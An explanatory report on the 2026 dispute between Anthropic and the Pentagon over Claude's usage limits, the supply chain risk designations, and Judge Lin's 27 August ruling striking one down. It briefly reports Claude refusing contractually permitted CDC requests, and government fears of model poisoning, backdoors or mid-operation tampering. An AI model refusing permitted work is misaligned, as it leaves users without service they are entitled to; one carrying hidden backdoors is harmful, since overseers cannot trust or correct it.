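# How the Trump administration and Anthropic responded to the August 2026 ruling against the Pentagon's blacklisting

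## The dispute and the two designations, autumn 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for its users. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier when someone might sabotage or subvert its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had punished the company unlawfully. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation,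 which the Department of Defense had made under a different statute.

### The demand and the refusal

The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon (the administration and the court papers call it the Department of War), had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in San Francisco on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the parties agree on most of it. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's contract terms barred military users from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance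 of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two usage restrictions and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude in any way the law permits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

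Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits on Claude's use mainly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring that uses be "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to. The Pentagon replied that Congress and the courts set the limits on military force, that the military decides within them, and that no supplier should hold a veto. These arguments mostly address different questions, so one can think that the Pentagon should decide how to fight and also that Claude is not ready for the job. Amodei took roughly that position, and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

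Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. By the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

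### The two Directives and the formal notices

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline ran out, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. In this post, the Presidential Directive, he gave the Pentagon and other agencies with Claude in their systems six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. He accused a "radical left, woke company" of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

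A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X what the court papers call the Hegseth Directive. He accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations and directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. This secondary boycott went much further than a decision to stop buying Claude. Read literally, it would have forced a firm that sells boots to the Army to stop using Claude for its bookkeeping.

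Agencies obeyed within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the Treasury announced it was ending all use of the company's products.

The Pentagon's written justification came after both posts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memorandum on 2 March. AI models, he wrote, are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon would be running a "black box" under the control of a hostile party. Michael traced the growth of the risk through the negotiations:

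- Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the military beyond the law.
- It claimed an "approval role" in operational decisions.
- It took the quarrel to the press while private talks were going on.
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

Needing Anthropic's approval would trouble a commander most. Michael later said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The remark can also be read as a concession, an offer to make exceptions to a restriction that had been in the contract from the start.

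Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March, with immediate effect. The two sides were still exchanging contract drafts that day.

### Why there were two designations

Two federal statutes provide for a supply chain risk label, and the Pentagon used both. Differences between them later decided cases. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. Congress created section 4713 of title 41 for the whole executive branch in the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018).

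| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may impose it | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, or weapons, and the information technology that goes into them | Information technology in general, including cloud services, telecommunications equipment, and products with information technology inside them |
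| Steps beforehand | Consultation with procurement officials; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; notice to Congress | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs; notice to the company, which has 30 days to object; a written finding on the same two points; notice to Congress |
| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency may act first, then notify the company and consider its objections |
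| Court | An ordinary federal district court | Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", so the government has to argue that the term covers an American company with a Top Secret clearance, even though the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had tied it to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 refers to "any person", which leaves the government to argue only about whether the risk exists. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received the designation, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of American court cases.

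The Pentagon most likely used both statutes to cover more of its purchases. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, while section 4713 covers the ordinary office technology that the Pentagon also buys in large quantities. Section 4713 normally requires more of the government, which must first give the company a chance to respond. A designation under that statute can lawfully take effect immediately only under the exception for urgent national security interests.

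Section 3252 also limits what the label allows a Secretary to do. He can keep a supplier out of contracts for the systems in question, refuse consent to a subcontract with it, or tell a contractor on such a system to exclude it. The section does not let him forbid contractors to deal with the company on unrelated business, so it did not authorize the secondary boycott.

### Two lawsuits

Because only the D.C. Circuit may review a Section 4713 designation, Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

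The San Francisco suit attacked the two Directives and the Section 3252 designation, and named a long list of agencies as defendants. Anthropic made five claims:

- The government had retaliated against it for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects.
- The government had given it no hearing before harming it, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- The President had acted *ultra vires*, that is, beyond any power that the Constitution or Congress gives him.
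- The Hegseth Directive and the designation broke the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts can set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious".
- The other agencies had broken the same act when they cut the company off.

Anthropic first asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or requires some conduct while a case runs. A permanent injunction follows final judgment. At the hearing on 24 March, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon can review any model before deploying it and that Anthropic cannot afterwards stop the model, change it or monitor its use (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Lin granted the injunction two days later. She found that Anthropic was likely to win its free speech and due process claims, and she rejected what she called "the Orwellian notion" that the government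 may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

Her order was narrower than either side's rhetoric implied. The injunction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) restored the position of 27 February, before the Directives. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Michael nonetheless called the order a "disgrace" and said it would disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations with the partners he chooses, according to the Associated Press (*Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

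Lin had stayed (temporarily suspended) her own order for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not request an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect. On 22 April the government asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had decided the parallel case, because the issues overlapped and the D.C. Circuit was already moving quickly. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 27 April, on condition that the government file a motion for appropriate relief within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case ended. Lin declined in late April to halt the San Francisco case, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026).

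Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to stay the Section 4713 designation. It submitted evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The judges denied the stay on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. The order decided only who should bear the risk while the case went on, and left open whether the designation was lawful. From then on, the government could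 enforce the Section 4713 designation but not the Section 3252 one.

The court agreed to expedite the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao heard argument on 19 May, with 15 minutes for each side, and asked for more briefs two days later. On 4 June Anthropic told them that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the designation. The company then filed a second petition, apparently against that decision. On 24 June the judges joined it to the first and ordered another round of briefs, which ran until 3 August, so the case was still open at the end of July. Three judges usually hear a federal appeal, and the losing party can ask all the court's active judges to hear the case again, which is called rehearing *en banc*.

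### The July hearing in San Francisco

In June both sides in the San Francisco case asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge gives when the parties do not dispute the key facts. Outside groups filed *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") briefs. Anthropic's supporters in the two cases included Microsoft, technology trade associations, retired military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. In the Washington case, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

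Lin heard the motions on Thursday 30 July. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse gives 27 July, but this looks like a mistake, because the cover of FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), a filing by civil liberties groups, carries the date 30 July, and reporters covered the hearing that day. Lin seems to have sent the lawyers her questions on Monday 27 July.

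Within the first five minutes of the hearing, the judge told the government that its position had not improved since March. "If anything," she said, the record "has gotten worse for the government", Axios reported in *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight* (2026). She saw no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model after delivery or "flip some kind of kill switch".

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account for the legal publication Lawfare, covers the argument that came next. Much of it concerned *Pickering*, a line of Supreme Court cases that gives the government more room to act on the speech of its employees and contractors than on the speech of the general public. James Harlow, for the Justice Department, said that *Pickering* applied because the government had acted as a customer. Lin asked whether it would still apply if the government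 ended the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that it could no longer trust them. Harlow said that it would, and that whether the government had violated the First Amendment would depend on the facts it could present. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that a government-wide ban and an order to third parties were acts of sovereign power, and nothing like an employer managing its staff.

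Harlow's best argument was that nobody can take a frontier model apart to check it against the specifications, as the military can with a rifle. He argued that the developer knows the model far better than the buyer does, and that with each new version it could add a guardrail that reflects its moral views and that the Pentagon may not discover until lives depend on it. He cited an incident in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for work that its contract allowed. He also pointed to a question that an Anthropic executive had reportedly asked another company about the use of Claude in a military operation. Harlow said Anthropic would have had no reason to ask unless it meant to judge the military's decisions.

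Mongan had answers to most of this. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had built a government version to avoid such refusals. One executive's question had led to no interference, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that he had no objection. Mongan said that opacity and privileged access are common to every frontier AI company, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. He also argued that a real saboteur would have promised anything and done the damage quietly, rather than take a public stand over two contract terms. Finally, he noted that the government had changed its argument. Michael's memorandum had focused on what Anthropic might do to Claude after deployment, and the government turned to what it might do beforehand only after the company showed that it had no access to the deployed model. The later argument is technically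 more plausible because Anthropic trains the model, but it applies equally to every other AI supplier.

Harlow conceded that Hegseth has no legal authority beyond the procurement actions in the statute, and said the secondary boycott was no longer part of the case. Mongan objected that the post was still on X, where every contractor could read it.

Lin also asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude since March. She suggested that reports of the Pentagon using more of Anthropic's models were hard to explain if it really feared the company would poison them. Harlow objected that the question called for confidential information and concerned events after the decisions under review, and he asked for a week to prepare a response. He said, however, that the Pentagon was winding down its use of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by 30 September.

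The lawyers ended by arguing about the remedy. A court that finds an agency's action unlawful normally cancels it, which lawyers call *vacatur*, and sends the matter back to the agency. The government asked Lin to send the designation back without canceling it if she found fault with it, arguing that the Pentagon could probably fix the defects and reach the same decision. Mongan did not object to sending it back but wanted it canceled first, and he saw no lawful way for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic again.

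*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an eyewitness report of the hearing, mentions a defense appropriation bill, then pending in Congress, that would forbid the government to designate a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Lin adjourned without ruling and said she would issue a written order.

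## What the 27 August ruling decided and ordered

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided all five of Anthropic's claims in a 59-page order on the evening of 27 August 2026. Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims and its challenge to Hegseth's own actions. It partly won its claim against the agencies that had cut it off, and lost its claim that the President had exceeded his powers. The order does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, which had never asked for that.

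Lin could consider sworn declarations and emails as well as the government's file when deciding the constitutional claims. On the administrative claims, she had to judge the designation mainly by the documents the Pentagon had certified as the basis for it, a record she called "slim", and to defer to any reasonable explanation she found there.

### The memo, the model and the email

The government's written case for the designation was Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March, which came too late for either Directive to have relied on it. Almost all the Pentagon's other supporting material dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit. The exception was a vendor's due diligence report of 26 February, but Lin found no evidence of the supposed risks in it.

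Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also wrote that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this.

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work. They said Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so to change anything it has to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the new model, partly with prompts that imitate real uses, before the Pentagon lets it replace the old one. The government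 submitted nothing to contradict this account, and Lin treated it as undisputed.

The government's argument changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning Anthropic might build unwanted behavior into a new version, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

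Lin counted this shift as evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. That is a little unfair to the government, which had raised the risk of updates from the start. Michael had mentioned unapproved changes by the vendor in his memo, and in its first court filing in March the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might alter the model "either before or during" operations, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The government dropped the more alarming half of its argument, which Michael had emphasized most.

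On the half that remained, Lin found that the Pentagon tests every model and controls when a new one is installed, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. She did not find that testing would always catch a flaw that a developer had deliberately hidden. The Pentagon had also mentioned an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, but did not claim that the audit had found anything.

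The most awkward document for the government was an email Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Of the latest contract draft, he wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government argued that continued bargaining helped its case, since officials determined to punish speech would have walked away. This argument has some merit, because if Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was what had destroyed trust, a signed deal might have restored it. But the government had also told the court that it feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, and a deal would not have resolved that concern.

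Lin concluded that negotiators had been working quietly towards a contract while Hegseth and the President publicly punished the company for criticizing them. She thought it plausible that the government would have made a deal once the punishment was over, and said that this only supported the claim of retaliation.

### Free speech and the contractor test

A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have, not merely could have, done the same thing without that motive.

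The government first argued that the case involved only a position in a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin rejected this. Amodei had argued in public about the limits on government use of AI, and the Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2018), a case about public-sector unions, that bargaining over a contract can raise matters of great public concern. The government did not contest the second element. As evidence of motive, Lin had Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and Michael's memo, which listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She saw little reason for the government to announce the measures on social media, before anyone had made the required findings, except to make an example of Anthropic.

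The government had a better argument about causation. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the administration took no action until Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused in silence. Lin replied that the two usage restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. The emails between Michael and Amodei stayed respectful throughout. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that their release was part of the reason Lin remarked in July that the record had become worse for the government. Nobody on the government side had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the Directives came one day after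 Amodei's public refusal.

Lin also reasoned that Anthropic could not have avoided the blacklisting by accepting the terms on 27 February, because the government feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights. This is probably the weakest step in her analysis, since by Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February offered the company that option. If Anthropic's refusal triggered the blacklisting, the government's argument about causation is stronger, at least for the Pentagon's own purchases. The refusal does much less to explain a ban at the Treasury or an order to every military contractor to drop Anthropic as a supplier.

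The parties also disputed whether this test applied. The government wanted the more lenient *Pickering* test, under which a court weighs the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations efficiently. The Supreme Court extended that test from employees to independent contractors in *Umbehr* (1996). The government said it had acted as a customer, and a customer has to trust the maker of a model it cannot inspect. According to Parloff's account of the July hearing, Harlow, for the Justice Department, added that the First Amendment lets officials treat what a company says as evidence of what it intends. He also said that "there should be deference" to the judgment of defense officials, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026).

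Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. The cases under *Pickering* concern dismissals, canceled contracts and refusals to award work, which any employer or customer might do. Here the government had permanently barred a company from every federal agency and told private firms to stop dealing with it. She added that making a public example of a company is meant to deter others, in this case other AI companies and defense contractors, and that deterring them is regulation. Harlow had conceded at the hearing that the *Pickering* framework does not cover measures beyond keeping or ending a contract.

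She then applied *Pickering* anyway, so that her ruling would not depend on that choice, and Anthropic won again. The measures went far beyond what a fear of tampering could justify, since they reached agencies with no role in national security. The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with that fear. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had continued to negotiate. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, on 7 April, White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would do this with a suspected saboteur.

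In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lin, had sided with the administration on an executive order although its talking points contained hostile remarks. Lin reasoned that this case was different because that order had a legitimate security purpose and no retaliatory language of its own, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put the hostility into the Directives themselves.

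### Due process

Anthropic first had to show an interest that the Fifth Amendment protects. Damage to reputation qualifies only when the government also takes away a legal right or status, a rule that lawyers call "stigma-plus". Courts then decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which more procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

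Lin found a close parallel in *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labeled Hesai, a technology firm, a "Chinese military company", which hurt its reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Anthropic had likewise lost the right to compete for federal work. The government argued that any stigma could not have been serious because Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her March injunction had blocked the measures.

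The government mainly argued that Anthropic could object after the designation, by asking the Pentagon to reconsider or by going to court. It also argued that Section 3252 allows officials to withhold information about a designation. Lin accepted that the government may sometimes act without warning, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before it disappears, and that many Section 3252 designations made this way would be lawful. But she saw no emergency here, because Anthropic could not change the models already in use and the Pentagon decided when to install new ones. As for secrecy, the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

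Anthropic knew that the Pentagon objected to its terms, and Hegseth had threatened the designation three days before the Directives. But Anthropic did not learn the factual basis for the designation until after it sued. A hearing could have made a difference, because Michael had misunderstood how Claude works and Anthropic could have corrected him before Hegseth signed anything.

### The administrative claims against Hegseth and the Pentagon

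Lin began her review under the Administrative Procedure Act with the secondary boycott. The government no longer defended it on the merits. It argued that Hegseth's post was not a final decision, because he had no power to issue such an order and could not have meant it literally. A Justice Department lawyer had conceded in March that the ban had "no legal effect", according to Law&Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'*. The lawyer replied "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it.

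She nevertheless held that the boycott was final, because Hegseth had written "effective immediately", called the decision final and never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also enforce it without saying so, by declining to give new contracts to firms that kept working with Anthropic. She observed that review for lack of authority would have no purpose if an agency could avoid it by pointing out that it lacked the authority to act.

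The designation itself failed on several grounds, most importantly the definition in Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Michael had written that Anthropic met this definition by insisting on contract terms that gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the definition as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, which have little in common with an open argument about contract terms.

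The government's more careful argument was that Anthropic's public hostility, and one executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation, showed that the company might turn to sabotage. Its lawyers said judges should defer to the Pentagon on such predictions because they fall within its expertise. Lin replied that deference requires some articulable basis for the prediction, and that nobody had explained why stubborn bargaining meant Anthropic might sabotage its software. Most vendors of defense software could try to slip something harmful into an update. If distrust alone were enough, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the statute would mean nothing. Lin did not hold that an "adversary" has to be foreign, so the government could still try to designate an American company on better evidence.

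The procedural errors were plainer. When notifying Congress, the Secretary must say which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were not reasonably available. Hegseth stated that there were none, but neither he nor Michael discussed any alternative in the record, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees contained no discussion of alternatives either. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The government argued in court that this would not prevent Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Michael had not raised that problem in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

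The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulations. According to Lin, the government conceded that it had made procedural errors but argued that they were harmless, because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. An error is harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result. Lin could not assume that Hegseth would have ignored a fuller assessment, or that Congress would have done nothing if it had received a proper explanation.

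Finally, she found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because the official reasons looked like a pretext. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency head to begin with a preferred outcome. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent about six weeks reconsidering the question, whereas Michael produced his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. She relied instead on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. She based her finding of pretext on the haste, the missing steps and the changing explanations. She admitted Michael's email of 4 March as further evidence, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. This part of the ruling is therefore harder to overturn by challenging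 her decision to look outside the official record.

The government relied on an internal memo in which Amodei told his staff that much of what the Pentagon and its new supplier OpenAI were saying was "just straight up lies". But this evidence came too late to support the designation. The government's own index dated the article that published the memo to 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and Lin found no sign that he had known of the memo.

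### What Anthropic lost

Lin ruled for the government on the claim that the Presidential Directive was *ultra vires*. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had cited only a few procurement laws in passing. Lin found that those citations did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic's loss on this claim changed little in practice, because she had already found that the Directive was unconstitutional retaliation, but it left open whether a president could order a similar ban for a reason unrelated to speech.

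Anthropic's other losses concerned individual agencies. It had invoked section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. The government replied that the agencies were merely choosing among optional software products, as any IT department does. Lin answered that agency after agency had cited the President's post to explain its action. But a court can review only final actions, and some agencies had suspended Claude or prepared to remove it without clearly making a final decision.

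| Agencies | Speech and due process claims | Section 558 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon; Treasury; State; Homeland Security; Energy; General Services Administration; Office of Personnel Management; Federal Housing Finance Agency; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Anthropic won | Anthropic won |
| Health and Human Services; Commerce; Veterans Affairs; Securities and Exchange Commission; NASA | Anthropic won | Government won, for lack of a final action |
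| National Endowment for the Arts; Social Security Administration; Federal Reserve Board; Executive Office of the President | Government won, because they took no part | Government won |

The five agencies in the middle row therefore gained little, because Lin still held that they had violated the Constitution by starting to carry out the President's order.

### The relief

Lin set out the remedy in a separate order of the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it has these parts:

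- A declaration that the government's actions violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act.
- A permanent injunction against implementing, enforcing or giving effect to the Directives.
- Vacatur of the Section 3252 designation, which went back to the Pentagon for any further decision.
- Vacatur of the secondary boycott, and of the steps that other agencies had taken to implement the Presidential Directive.

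The government objected to nearly all of this. It said that a court cannot issue a declaration against the President. Lin answered that the President was not a party to the case and that the relief was directed at the agencies. She also refused to send the designation back without vacating it, as the government had asked in July. Courts decide whether to vacate by weighing how serious the errors are against the disruption that vacating would cause. The D.C. Circuit had left the label in place in *Hesai*, but it had found only procedural faults. Lin had found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, and the government could not name any harm from five months under the March injunction.

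A harder objection was based on *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that a court should not add an injunction if vacatur already repairs the injury. Lin assumed that this rule applied but held that vacatur would not repair Anthropic's injury. Canceling the designation would give Anthropic no constitutional relief from the Presidential Directive, and it would not stop agencies from carrying out the Directive again or retaliating in a new way.

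Lin also had to find that Anthropic faced harm that money could not repair. The government said the company was speaking freely, had risen in value and still had its federal contracts. Lin attributed all of this to the preliminary injunction. Anthropic estimated that without an injunction it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by billions of dollars. The government did not rebut this estimate. It had also declined to agree to an order against the measures, so Lin could not assume it would refrain from using them.

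The law firm Jones Walker, which analyzed the decision for technology vendors, wrote that each of Anthropic's three winning grounds would support the relief on its own. That seems right for the designation but more doubtful for the Presidential Directive. By Lin's reasoning, that part of the injunction rests on the constitutional claims, so it would lose most of its support if an appeals court reversed her on both.

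The government asked for a seven-day stay like the one Lin had granted in March. She refused because the agencies had obeyed the earlier injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm from it, so the relief took effect at once. It had one small exception, for the Federal Housing Finance Agency's actions as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Anthropic had not answered the government's argument on that point.

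Harlow had asked in July that any order preserve the agencies' ordinary right to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin agreed that her order did not prevent the government from lawfully ending its contracts with the company, and wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Pentagon could continue its move to other providers. The Pentagon could also try to designate Anthropic again under Section 3252, as long as it met the statute's definition, followed the required steps and was not retaliating for speech. The ruling did not affect the Section 4713 designation, which remained in force.

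## First responses, 27 August to 10 September

Anthropic commented on the ruling within hours. A spokesperson welcomed the finding that the designation was unlawful and said the company remained "focused on working productively with the government" to use AI for national security, Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The sentences reporters quoted did not mention Hegseth or the two usage restrictions. Anthropic had reasons to sound conciliatory. The second designation was still before the D.C. Circuit, and the company was preparing to go public, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

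Administration officials were slower to respond. The Pentagon did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), and the White House did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. Neither news agency quoted any reaction from Hegseth or new comment from the Justice Department. Weinger and the Associated Press both expected the government to appeal, but neither named an official who had promised an appeal.

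On 28 August the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, offered a fuller defense of the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to operational uncertainty. He accepted that courts may review national security claims, and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he said a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." In his view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

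This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin had said it was free to do. It is a weaker defense of the designation she struck down, because she read Section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage. Anthropic also could not withhold or alter a model it had already delivered.

### Michael's account of the negotiations

Michael gave the most detailed account from an official, in an interview with the Ruthless Podcast, a conservative political show. At the end of August, the pseudonymous military blogger CDR Salamander published a transcript of the relevant part in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Michael does not mention the ruling in the transcript, so he may have given the interview before the ruling.

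Michael began by saying that the Biden administration had tried to control AI through an executive order regulating models that used more than a certain amount of computing power. He said a favored company, Anthropic, had helped write the order before deploying its models first in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. He also said Anthropic wanted to control the country's system of government and give it to a "machine god", but offered no evidence for either claim.

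Six months into his job, Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work and read the contract. He said he found 25 pages of restrictions, which ruled out using Claude for battlefield management or even missile defense. He called Anthropic in and asked it to allow all lawful uses, arguing that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon where it can fly a plane. Anthropic's people replied that the terms reflected their moral values and cited Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Michael recalled asking, "What about our Constitution?"

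Michael then put two scenarios to Anthropic's people. In one, a drone swarm approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI separates the real drones from the decoys and aims a laser at the real ones. Anthropic's people said they could probably work on that. In the other, the military has two minutes to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile from space. According to Michael, they told him to call them. He said Anthropic later denied this, but that 20 people in the room had been listening and the former soldiers among them "were about to lose it".

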